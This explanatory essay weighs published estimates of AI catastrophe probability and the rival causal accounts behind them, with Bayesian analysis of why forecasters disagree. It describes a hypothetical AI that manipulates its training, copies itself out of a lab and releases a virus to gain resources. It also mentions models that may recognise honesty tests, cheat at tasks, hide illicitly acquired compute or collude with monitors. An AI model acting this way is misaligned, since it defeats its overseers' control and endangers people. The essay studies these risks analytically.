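# Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe when the causal mechanism is disputed

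## The event, the rival accounts of how it would happen, and the numbers in circulation

AI researchers, company executives and forecasters publish estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, meaning the chance that AI development will kill a large part of humanity or permanently end human control over the future. These estimates, often informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom", range from under 0.5% to 99.99%. The people who make them also disagree about the mechanism, the causal chain by which AI development would lead to a catastrophe (many writers call it a threat model).

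The numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted the reply. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and added that Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain). He rated the risk from existing models as low and did not explain how later ones would kill everyone, as GDN Online noted.

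A day later Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, discussed the figure on the BBC. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes him as calling 10% "not unreasonable" while conceding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called extinction predictions irresponsible in an interview covered in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), and said on a podcast that Hinton's number was "not grounded on science". Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports Hinton's reply that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The two men largely agree that nobody knows how to derive such a number, but disagree about what to do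 with it.

### Which event, by when, and on what condition

Hinton has given roughly the same figure for years, but not always for the same event. In a 2025 interview that Fortune covered, he put the chance that AI systems take over at "10% to 20%" and called it a wild guess. Later that year, *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reported 10–20% as his estimate of the chance of human extinction within three decades. A takeover need not kill everyone. If someone puts the chance of a takeover at 20% and thinks half of all takeovers would end in extinction, their estimate for extinction by that route is 10%.

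"Doom" covers at least three events:

- **Extinction** is the death of every human being.
- **A global catastrophe** is the death of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. At present that means more than 800 million people.
- **An existential catastrophe** is either extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, which includes permanent loss of control to AI.

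Extinction falls inside both of the wider categories, so it can't be more likely than either of them over the same period. (An extinction spread thinly over many decades would be an exception, because it would not meet the five-year threshold.) The two wider categories overlap, but neither contains the other. An engineered pandemic could kill a billion people and leave a civilisation that recovers, while an AI system could take permanent control of a world in which most people live on. Loss of control also comes in degrees. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a 2025 report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, grades it by severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

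The table lists some published figures and the events they refer to. Amodei's figure comes from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Yampolskiy's comes from Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). *The Problem* sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Harford reports the forecasts made by AI systems in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO) project. A dash means that these sources give nothing for that term.

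| Who | Figure | Event | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | a decade | — |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2025 | 10–20% | AI systems take over | — | — |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | — | — |
| MIRI's research leadership | over 90% | extinction | — | no aggressive policy response in the near term |
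| AIRO's AI forecasters, 2026 | under 0.5% / under 5% | AI kills about 10% of the world's population | 2030 / 2050 | — |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom" | — | — |

Amodei's entry is the hardest to use, since "really, really badly" could describe almost anything from an economic depression to extinction. In his essay on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he says he is not trying to communicate likelihood.

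The time horizon of an estimate matters more than it seems to. If the chance of extinction is the same every year, 10% over a decade is about 1.05% a year and grows to 27% over thirty years. Hinton's 10–20% over three decades would then be only 3.5–7% per decade, well below Hubinger's estimate. But if superintelligence arrives soon and nearly all the danger falls in the few years after it, the ten-year and thirty-year figures almost coincide, and the two men agree. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Hinton used to expect the danger in thirty to fifty years, then in ten to twenty, and now thinks it could come in ten or fewer (*“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听*, 2026). Keeping the estimate at 10% while cutting the period to a third implies about three times the annual risk.

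Conditions can produce even larger gaps. Write *E* for extinction and *C* for the condition attached to a forecast. The overall probability is then

P(*E*) = P(*E* | *C*) × P(*C*) + P(*E* | not *C*) × P(not *C*),

where P(*E* | *C*) means the probability of *E* given that *C* holds. MIRI's 90% is a conditional forecast of this kind, with *C* the absence of an aggressive policy response. A person could accept it in full, think extinction only 1% likely if governments do respond, and believe there is a 90% chance that they will. That person's overall figure is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 10%. Few people have so much faith in governments, so the gap between MIRI and Hubinger is probably real, but nobody can read its size off the two headline numbers.

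Axios quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that September, as expecting permanent loss of control if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and as saying that most people "could die" if control is lost. Neither statement gives a probability that its condition will hold, though he did tell readers that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

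The blog post *Stop talking about p(doom)* argues that people should drop the term. A commenter on the post imagines a conversation in which one person gives a p(doom) of 90%, meaning that humanity loses power to AI, and the other gives 5%, meaning that everyone dies. Both think the loss of power is very likely, but the second person is willing to accept it. They disagree about values but leave thinking they disagree about a forecast.

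Some of the numbers, however, conflict under any choice of definition. If the probability that AI kills everyone by 2036 is over 10%, the probability that it kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 must also be over 10%. AIRO's forecasters put the second probability at under 5%.

### The rival mechanisms

**Takeover by misaligned systems.** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers cannot choose what the AI systems they train end up pursuing. They argue that a superintelligence with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and prevent interference, and that humans would be in the way. In their illustrative scenario, an AI called Sable manipulates its own training, copies itself out of the laboratory and releases a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and physical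 resources. Hinton holds a version of this view. He warns in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) that an AI given an ordinary goal may derive subgoals that lead it to get rid of people, with no malicious human involved.

**Gradual loss of human influence.** *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a coup. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in those roles, the dependence weakens, and each institution that drifts away from human interests makes it harder to correct the others. In the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's related account of accumulative risk, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, make a society less resilient until a shock it could once have absorbed causes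 irreversible collapse.

**Deliberate misuse** means that someone uses an obedient AI to cause mass death or gain absolute power. A study in *The Lancet* in October 2026 named malicious use of AI among 17 global threats to human health, as Euronews reported in *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) quoted a statement that the likelihood "remains low". Much depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, expects defenders to gain more in cybersecurity, because AI makes flaws easier to find and patch. In his essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he is less sure about biological weapons, where attackers may already have access to materials and mainly lack knowledge. He also worries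 about a small group using AI to seize a democratic state, which could be an existential catastrophe even if few people died.

**Failures in weapons or infrastructure.** Error or escalation could also cause a catastrophe, even if no AI system is hostile and no one intends mass death. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation argued in 2018 that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, for instance by helping a state find its opponent's hidden missiles. A state that fears losing its missiles has a reason to fire them early. AI could also give bad advice in a crisis, or fail in many power grids and hospitals at once.

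*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect large effects spread over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly and restrict them most where mistakes are dangerous. They consider accidents and misuse serious risks that societies handle with the familiar tools of regulation, security and resilience. They regard a runaway superintelligence as speculative and reject probabilities of catastrophe as a basis for policy.

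### Disagreeing about a number and disagreeing about the mechanism

Barak and the two MIRI authors disagree largely about how likely an AI is to develop a hidden long-term goal. Both sides accept that a sufficiently capable system with such a goal could take over, but Barak thinks the goal is less likely to arise. He describes the failures of current models as "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model may cheat at its assigned task or break common-sense limits to finish it, but does not pretend to work on the task while pursuing an unrelated goal of its own. If stronger models keep to that pattern, developers can use one AI to monitor another without fear that the two will collude. Barak concedes that scheming could emerge as capabilities grow, so catching a capable model pursuing a secret long-term goal would count against his view on his own terms.

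Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the steps in Yudkowsky and Soares's account describe how a technology enters the world at all, which is a deeper disagreement than putting a lower probability on one step. The two camps would therefore interpret the same test result differently. If a model hid its intentions, Yudkowsky and Soares would see an early stage of takeover, while Narayanan and Kapoor would see a defect that will slow adoption until engineers fix it. The result matters less to Kulveit and colleagues, because humans could lose influence through systems that do exactly what their users ask. They would learn more from the share of income going to workers, or from how far governments still depend on their citizens.

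A person can also believe in several mechanisms at once. Their probabilities can't simply be added, because the mechanisms overlap. The total lies between the largest single probability and the sum, so somebody who gives takeover 5% and misuse 3% should put the chance of at least one of them between 5% and 8%. Barak guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, no single cause will be responsible. He calls that case a "hot mess", and it makes estimating the mechanisms separately difficult.

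### Frequencies, credences and the three families of method

A frequency is the share of cases in which something happened. If 3 in every 1,000 houses of some type burned down last year, an insurer can work with that frequency. Nobody has one for AI catastrophe, because none has occurred. Hubinger's and Hinton's figures are credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Huang's complaint is strongest if only frequencies count as scientific, but people routinely form credences about unrepeated events, and these can be checked in bulk against how many of the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% probability will happen.

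The psychologist Philip Tetlock built his research on checking forecasts against outcomes. Harford summarises the method as pinning a forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting, which he calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans. Tetlock's work popularised the term superforecaster, meaning a generalist selected for a strong record on short-range questions, mostly geopolitical ones. Panels of superforecasters have given much lower median probabilities of AI catastrophe than panels of AI specialists. People disagree about whether skill at forecasting next year's elections carries over to an unprecedented technology.

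A single percentage also doesn't show how confident someone is in it. Axios observed that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Odds ten times higher correspond to about 53%, and odds ten times lower to about 1%. Someone who answers "10%" but whose odds could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction has therefore ruled out very little.

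Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling", a remark that Scribner quotes. Three families of methods are meant to give firmer estimates. Frequency methods use a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to learn from, and calculate the base rate, how often the event occurred in that set. Decomposition splits the catastrophe into steps, estimates the probability of each step given that the earlier ones occurred, and multiplies these probabilities. Expert elicitation uses a formal procedure to collect probabilities from people with relevant knowledge and combine them.

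## Theory: when evidence can settle a probability and when it cannot

All three families of method need evidence that bears on the catastrophe, and such evidence can exist even for an event that has never happened. No asteroid has ever destroyed a civilisation, yet astronomers can estimate the probability of such an impact, and their colleagues broadly accept the estimate.

### Asteroid impact: an agreed mechanism

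Small objects hit the Earth's atmosphere all the time, and larger ones have left craters here and on the Moon. Astronomers use thousands of these impacts, along with telescope counts of asteroids still in orbit, to draw a size-frequency curve, which gives the average time between impacts of each size. Researchers can also use an asteroid's mass and speed to calculate the energy of a collision, the dust it would throw up and the cooling that would follow. This lets them estimate roughly how large an asteroid must be to do global harm (about a kilometre across is a common estimate). They can then use the curve to find the annual probability of an impact of that size.

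If a sky survey turns up few large asteroids, that favours a low impact rate for every astronomer, whatever they believed before, because they all agree on how many objects the survey should find at each rate. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that two people who start with very different estimates will end up agreeing if the quantity is identified, meaning that different values of it would produce different long-run data, and if neither has any doubt about how the data arise. Asteroid impact comes close to meeting both conditions. With AI, people dispute the process that would produce the catastrophe, so either condition may fail.

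### Two analysts and a disputed mechanism

When people dispute the mechanism, the probability of catastrophe is an average over the rival accounts:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(mechanism *i*) × P(catastrophe | mechanism *i*),

where Σ means the sum over all the accounts. They must exclude one another and cover every possibility. Someone who takes both takeover and misuse seriously therefore needs four cases: takeover alone, misuse alone, both, and neither. The simplest version has only two, in which a takeover mechanism is either real or not.

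Suppose that analysts A and B agree that catastrophe has a 40% chance if the mechanism is real and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. A gives the mechanism a credence of 50% and B gives it 2%. Their totals are

A: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.001 ≈ 20%

B: 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.9%.

They accept the same conditional probabilities but still differ by a factor of 22, entirely because of their different priors, the credences they held before seeing the evidence.

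Bayes' rule determines how much a new observation should change a prior. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the mechanism is real, divided by its probability if the mechanism isn't. An analyst multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to get the new odds. Analyst A starts at odds of 1 to 1 and analyst B at 1 to 49.

| Observation | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 0.9% |
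| An event that both accounts predict equally well (ratio 1) | 20% | 0.9% |
| An event that both analysts think ten times likelier if the mechanism is real | 36% | 7% |
| The same event, but B thinks it ten times likelier if the mechanism is not real | 36% | 0.2% |

Even after the agreed event, the two totals differ by a factor of five, and the gap between them has grown from 19 to about 30 percentage points. More independent events of the same kind would close it. The totals would be 40% and 27% after a second event, and 40% and 38% after a third. But if B reads the event the opposite way, a single observation widens the disagreement to a factor of 200.

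The early 2026 blog post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that real disputes about AI catastrophe mostly involve observations that change nothing or that the two sides read in opposite ways. It calls a probability canonical if it stays stable across reasonable scientific frameworks given the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical, but the author thinks the probability of AI catastrophe is not. The author accepts assigning probabilities to beliefs, but claims that even a reasoner with unlimited computing power and perfect logic would have no single number to converge on. Most of the mathematics is standard, and an appendix separates it from the author's additions.

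### Evidence that fits both accounts

Another year of AI development without a catastrophe is consistent both with an account that predicts a later disaster and with one that predicts none. The author calls this evidential screening, a new name for known arithmetic. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) recounts an example adapted from Karl Popper with two hypotheses: all swans are white, or all swans are black except in Raleigh, where they are white. A person who never leaves Raleigh can count white swans for a lifetime without changing the odds between the two. Popper called this result "shattering" because the person will end up preferring whichever hypothesis they preferred at the start.

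Whether a year of AI development without catastrophe resembles a white swan in Raleigh depends on what the dangerous account predicts. Suppose the 40% in the example refers to the coming decade. The chance of surviving the decade is then 60% if the mechanism is real and 99.9% if it isn't. Survival therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.6 and should lower A's credence from 50% to about 38%, ignoring the complication that only survivors can make the observation. The ratio stays at 1 only if the mechanism poses no danger until AI reaches a level of capability it has not yet reached. Many people who expect a takeover believe this, so the premise is reasonable for the years so far. But the post also claims that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged, which could be true only if AI stayed below the dangerous level throughout.

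Economists use the concept of partial identification when more data of the same kind cannot settle a question. Charles Manski developed much of the theory. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) defines a quantity as partially identified if the data and the assumptions a researcher is willing to make rule out some of its logically possible values but leave a range rather than a single value.

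Manski's basic case is missing data. Suppose researchers follow a large group of patients, lose track of 20% of them, and find that 10% of the rest have died. The observed patients contribute 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percentage points, to the overall death rate. The missing 20% may all have survived or all have died, so the rate lies between 8% and 28%. Following ten times as many patients won't narrow this range if the researchers still lose one in five. They could assume that the missing patients resemble the others, which would give exactly 10%, but that assumption may be false. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, which holds that an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger.

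The post lists the formal link between evidential screening and Manski's ranges among its new contributions. In the two-analyst example, if no evidence constrains the credence in the mechanism, the probability of catastrophe can lie anywhere from 0.1% (the mechanism is certainly not real) to 40% (it certainly is). A's 20% and B's 0.9% both fall in that range, and the data don't support one over the other. The range excludes 90%, but only because A and B agree on the conditional probabilities, which many people in real disputes don't.

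Climate scientists also have several models and no way of choosing among them. Several dozen groups run models that share the same basic physics but differ in which processes they include and how they represent them. According to Manski, comparison with the historical climate has not produced an unambiguous ranking. He recommends that scientists report what each credible model predicts instead of merging them into one projection. The resulting ranges can seem too wide to use. William Cochran, one of three statisticians who proposed worst-case calculations for incomplete surveys in 1954, later complained of this in his own proposal. Manski answers that when a range is wide, researchers should admit that they cannot draw the conclusion they wanted. This seems right as a description of the evidence on AI catastrophe, though a range from 0.1% to 40% leaves most of a government's problem unsolved.

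### Evidence that people read in opposite ways

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* builds its main example on two well-known writers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building artificial general intelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise prove fatal, since everyone now alive will die anyway if nothing changes. Yudkowsky replied with a mocking parable in which people welcome an incoming asteroid in the hope of immortality. Now suppose that a company releases a model that finds a great many zero-day exploits, ways of attacking software through flaws its makers don't know about. On the asteroid view, capabilities are outrunning control, so the risk has gone up. On the surgery view, the discovery may be the warning that gets governments to act in time, so the risk has gone down. (The author stresses that these are hypothetical readings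 and not positions the two men have taken.)

Such behaviour can be rational. Nielsen and Stewart show in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that a shared piece of evidence moves two people further apart in opposite directions exactly when their likelihood ratios fall on opposite sides of 1. In their example, two polling experts learn who has won the primaries for an election with four candidates, two from each party. The first expert thinks the first party has picked its weaker candidate and lowers that party's chance of winning from 42% to 33%. The second thinks the same candidate is the strongest of the four and raises the party's chance from 58% to 67%.

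The pollsters split because they also disagree about the strength of the candidates. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) explains why a second matter like this is necessary. Earlier economists had proved that a signal cannot push two people's beliefs apart in this way if the question has only one dimension and they agree on how probable the signal is under each answer. It can if the question has several dimensions. The split can last through unlimited data only if there is also partial identification, meaning that some other state of the world produces exactly the same observations as the true one.

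In the zero-day example, the second dimension is how governments respond to frightening demonstrations. Both sides could agree that the discovery is bad news if governments ignore it and much less bad if they react well, and then watch what governments do. So when two people react to evidence in opposite ways, which lowered B's probability to 0.2% in the two-analyst example, they may be treating two questions as one, and one of those questions may be fairly easy to investigate.

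The problem is harder when people doubt what the signals mean. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) describes inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites looks conclusive. But if the inspectors find it in every building in the country, they should suspect that the detector is faulty. AI evaluators can face a similar problem. A model that passes most honesty tests is probably fairly honest, but one that passes all of them may be honest or may have learned to recognise the tests.

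The three economists prove that even a vanishingly small doubt of this kind can prevent two people from ever agreeing about the underlying state, although they come to agree about what data they will see next. Agreement survives such small doubts if the probability of extreme surprises falls off very fast, but may not if extreme surprises remain reasonably likely. The paper also shows that when the doubt is small, the two people's beliefs come close together and stay close for a long time before drifting apart again. Governments make decisions within years, so this long middle period matters more to them than the infinite limit. However, the result requires the doubt to be small, and doubts about what AI tests measure are not.

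The post also models how disagreement develops over time. It treats the gap between two people's log-odds as a random walk, in which each observation widens or narrows the gap by a limited amount. If more than half of the observations widen it, the two may never agree. If fewer than half do, they eventually will, though the author expects this to take far longer than any policy can wait. The wait depends heavily on the share of observations that widen the gap. A's and B's odds on the mechanism start 5.6 doublings apart. If each observation shifts the gap by one doubling and 40% of observations widen it, the expected wait is about 28 observations. At 49%, it is about 280. The post does not estimate the real share.

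*Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* (Dorst) points out that a standard Bayesian's beliefs cannot drift in a predictable direction. If an analyst puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, is 90% sure that next year's model will find many zero-day exploits, and would then move to 21%, the analyst must also be prepared to drop to 11% if the model finds none, since 0.9 × 21 + 0.1 × 11 = 20. An analyst who raises the estimate at every alarming headline, but never lowers it when an expected headline fails to appear, isn't following Bayes' rule. Some of the polarisation in public argument about AI may come from this error, and it would shrink if people also lowered their estimates when expected bad news didn't arrive.

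### Priors and the language of description

When evidence cannot settle a probability, the answer depends on priors, and the post argues that these depend on the concepts a person thinks in. The argument uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. A reasoner considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. But a program's length depends on the programming language. A takeover takes few words to describe in a language whose basic vocabulary includes misaligned goals, while a language built around institutions and incentives might first need a long definition of such goals.

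By the invariance theorem, a standard result, changing languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the languages. Philosophers widely accept that no prior is right for everyone, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes this as the establishment view among Bayesians. He presents Solomonoff's approach as an attempt to escape that view, and recounts a proof, following Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence in which the predictor gives each next symbol a probability of at most one half.

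The author adds a theorem about how much the final probability can differ between two languages. It assumes that hypotheses fall into a high-risk cluster and a low-risk cluster, and that switching languages reverses which cluster is simpler. Suppose the high-risk cluster is ten bits simpler than the other in one language and ten bits more complex in the second. If no evidence separates the clusters, the high-risk cluster gets 99.9% of the weight in the first language and 0.1% in the second. With the figures from the two-analyst example, the final probabilities are 40% and 0.14%, which span almost the entire range in dispute.

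The theorem is sound as a conditional statement, but its result depends mostly on the reversal it assumes. The author suggests that "perhaps" Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's concepts differ in this way but doesn't measure any description lengths. The result also depends on nearly all of the weight lying in clusters that switch places. If half of the weight instead belonged to moderate hypotheses, with a 5% chance of catastrophe, which both languages express equally easily, the totals would be about 22% and 2.6%, and the disagreement would shrink from a factor of nearly 300 to a factor of nine.

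The example of Bostrom and Yudkowsky doesn't show that different concepts lead to different probabilities either, because in this exchange they disagree about which risks are worth taking. The author acknowledges in a footnote that Bostrom's analysis takes the probability of catastrophe as an input and considers values from 1% to 99%. Manski would object to an earlier step in the argument. He knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and without that belief, a shorter description is no reason to prefer a hypothesis. A's 50% and B's 2% might come from arguments about how training works, or from experience with earlier technologies, and people can examine those directly.

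Another footnote in the post cites Nielsen and Stewart on the possibility of permanent disagreement. Their result qualifies a classic theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins about two people who share an ever-growing stream of evidence that eventually settles every question. If the second person gives a nonzero probability to everything the first considers possible, the first should be certain that their opinions will merge. Nielsen and Stewart show that without this condition even ideal reasoners can polarise permanently, and they add that rationality does not require the condition. When an outcome can fall anywhere on a continuous scale, such as the exact length of a boxing match, people have to give some possibilities probability zero.

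For disputes about AI, though, the condition is easier to meet than the footnote suggests. Solomonoff's method gives every computable hypothesis some weight in every language, so ideal reasoners who use it never rule out each other's mechanisms. B doesn't either, and evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 49 would raise B's 2% to even odds. The real obstacle is time, because the Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees agreement only in the limit of infinite evidence, and a catastrophe, if one happens, may come long before the two sides are close to agreeing.

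### Defining "permanent loss"

So far A and B have at least agreed on the event. The second half of the argument in *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* concerns existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A loss is permanent if there is some time after which recovery never happens, and nobody can confirm that by watching for a finite period. If a rule classifies a future as lost after examining its first thousand years, it misclassifies any future that is identical for those thousand years but in which people recover the year after.

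The paper turns this into a theorem with two parts. First, the rule's error has a minimum, which shrinks as the rule grows longer. Second, to classify more of the difficult cases correctly, a rule needs more and more incompressible information, which no computer program can generate. The paper concludes that people have to supply this information from their own worldviews, so a more precise definition makes the estimate depend more on whoever wrote the definition. A further conjecture remains unproved, that the best rules of a given length in two different languages would classify some futures differently.

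The theorem limits practical estimates less than this suggests. The minimum error halves with each bit added to the rule, so for a 100-bit rule it is around 10⁻³⁰ times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Deciding whether the risk is nearer 1% or 20% doesn't require that much accuracy. The theorem also applies only to events that depend on the endless future, whereas observers could establish by counting whether more than 10% of the people alive have died within five years.

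Ordinary vagueness about what counts as a catastrophe is a bigger problem. If AI systems left humanity one planet in comfort and kept the rest of the universe, some people would call this a permanent loss of potential and others a good outcome. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* compares several definitions, including some based on loss of value. One depends on how much value the future turns out to contain, which again means waiting for the end. Another avoids the wait by counting an event as a catastrophe if it greatly lowers the expected value of the future, given present evidence. But expected value depends on probabilities, so two people who dispute the mechanism could watch the same event and disagree about whether the catastrophe had already happened.

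### Whether everyday evidence discriminates

A commenter on the post rejected its central premise. If the inhabitants of a planet that no meteor had ever hit saw one the size of the Moon heading towards them, they would have no precedent, but they could know enough physics to work out what would happen. The commenter argued that AI is similar, because debates about AI catastrophe involve algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and the world is full of evidence about all of these. On this view, an ideal reasoner would already have more than enough evidence to overwhelm any prior. With unlimited computing power, it could simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence and count how many survived.

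The author replied that the inhabitants of the planet face an unprecedented event with a familiar mechanism, whereas with AI the mechanism is in dispute. Even a large amount of data is useful only if the competing theories predict it differently. Models of the world are modular, so someone can add either a theory of deceptive AI or a theory of stable institutions to the same successful account of present-day algorithms and politics. Both combinations then predict the present equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Computing power for the simulations cannot replace the missing data, because the reasoner doesn't know which laws of development to simulate.

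The point about the simulations is right, but the point about modularity is weaker because it compares the theories after each side has adjusted its own to fit what happened. Bayes' rule uses the probability that a theory gave to an observation beforehand. If an account of AI gave rapid adoption by hospitals and banks a 10% chance, and adoption turns out to be rapid, its supporters can add a module that explains why. The original account still becomes less probable relative to a rival that gave rapid adoption a 50% chance. The amendment may also undermine the account's conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that societies can manage AI partly because they think adoption is slow. If they had to give up that claim, they would need another reason for their confidence.

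Disputes about AI catastrophe differ a good deal in whether available data can help settle them. Barak and the MIRI authors disagree about hidden long-term goals. Everyday evidence from AI laboratories bears on that question, so it is false that no available data can distinguish between their views. That claim is much closer to the truth for people who expect current systems to behave well and disagree only about what happens once AI exceeds human abilities, because they can agree about every experiment so far and keep their priors.

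### Agreeing in advance on what an event would show

The post's remedy is for the rival camps to agree on precursors, observable events that would have to come before a catastrophe. One example in the post is an AI system acquiring $100 million worth of illicit computing resources on its own. Another, from public health, is sustained transmission between people, which must precede a pandemic of a new disease. The two sides must also agree, before the event, on whether it would raise or lower the probability of catastrophe. Otherwise, they could observe the same event and draw opposite conclusions. Sceptical and worried forecasters have looked for such events in organised debates.

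Agreement on the direction of the update is not enough. Suppose A thinks a precursor is ten times as likely if the mechanism is real, and B thinks it is only 1.1 times as likely. Both raise their estimates when the precursor occurs, but A moves to 36% and B moves from 0.9% to about 1%, so they end up further apart. They also need to agree, at least roughly, on the size of the likelihood ratio. This is hard to achieve because someone who thinks a mechanism is far-fetched will usually have another explanation for any sign of it.

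Where they do agree, even the precursor's absence is informative, because the precursor is more likely if the mechanism is real. Suppose both analysts give it a 50% chance of occurring in a given year if the mechanism is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. A year without it has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and reduces A's total from 20% to 14%. If each year is treated as independent evidence, five such years reduce A's total to 1.6% and B's to 0.13%.

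That calculation assumes that people would notice the precursor. An AI system that acquired computing resources illicitly would have reason to hide them. If observers would catch only one case in five and never raise a false alarm, a year without a detection has a ratio of 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, and A's total falls only to 19%. Even if people noticed the precursor, a takeover that followed within days would leave the two camps little time to act after they agreed on the probability. An earlier event, such as a model concealing a long-term goal from its developers, would leave more time, but the camps would be less likely to agree on what it showed.

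## Historical frequencies: survival records and reference classes

Humanity's survival so far is also evidence. A long record of survival counts against a high annual risk of extinction, since a high risk would probably have ended the record long ago. But the simplest frequency, extinctions divided by years, isn't a sensible estimate of the risk, because it is zero now and would have been zero after a single year too.

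### A bound from 200,000 years of survival

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use this reasoning to limit the risk from all natural hazards combined, including any that nobody has identified. They assume a constant extinction rate of μ per year. The probability that a species lasts at least *t* years is then

P(*T* ≥ *t*) = e^(−μ*t*),

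where *T* is the species' total lifespan. Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so the paper takes *t* as 200,000. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is e^(−20), or about one in 500 million. At one in a million a year, it is 82%.

To turn this into a bound, a researcher has to decide how improbable the record must be before rejecting a rate. If the threshold is one in a million, then μ = ln(1,000,000) / 200,000 ≈ 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000 a year, and the paper treats anything higher as almost impossible. A threshold of one in ten gives 1 in 87,000, and higher rates than that are merely unlikely. (Both thresholds describe how well a rate predicts the record. Someone with very strong prior reasons to expect a high rate could still believe in one.)

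The bound also depends on when the record starts. If it starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the bound falls from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 870,000.

The paper compares its bound with other data. Typical mammal species die out at a rate of at most about two per million years, and the median species of hominin (humans and their close extinct relatives) lasted between 600,000 and a million years. Both imply extinction rates well below the bound. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen more than once every 87,000 years, and one estimate puts them at one every 17,000 years. But people survived the most severe eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

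The bound covers only hazards that have stayed constant or declined over the whole period. Humanity's survival through 200,000 years of asteroids and volcanoes is not evidence about a danger that arose last century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, those odds would put the extinction risk in that year alone at more than four times the 1-in-14,000 limit. Kennedy's odds were a credence and the 0.1% is an assumption, but the survival record does not contradict either.

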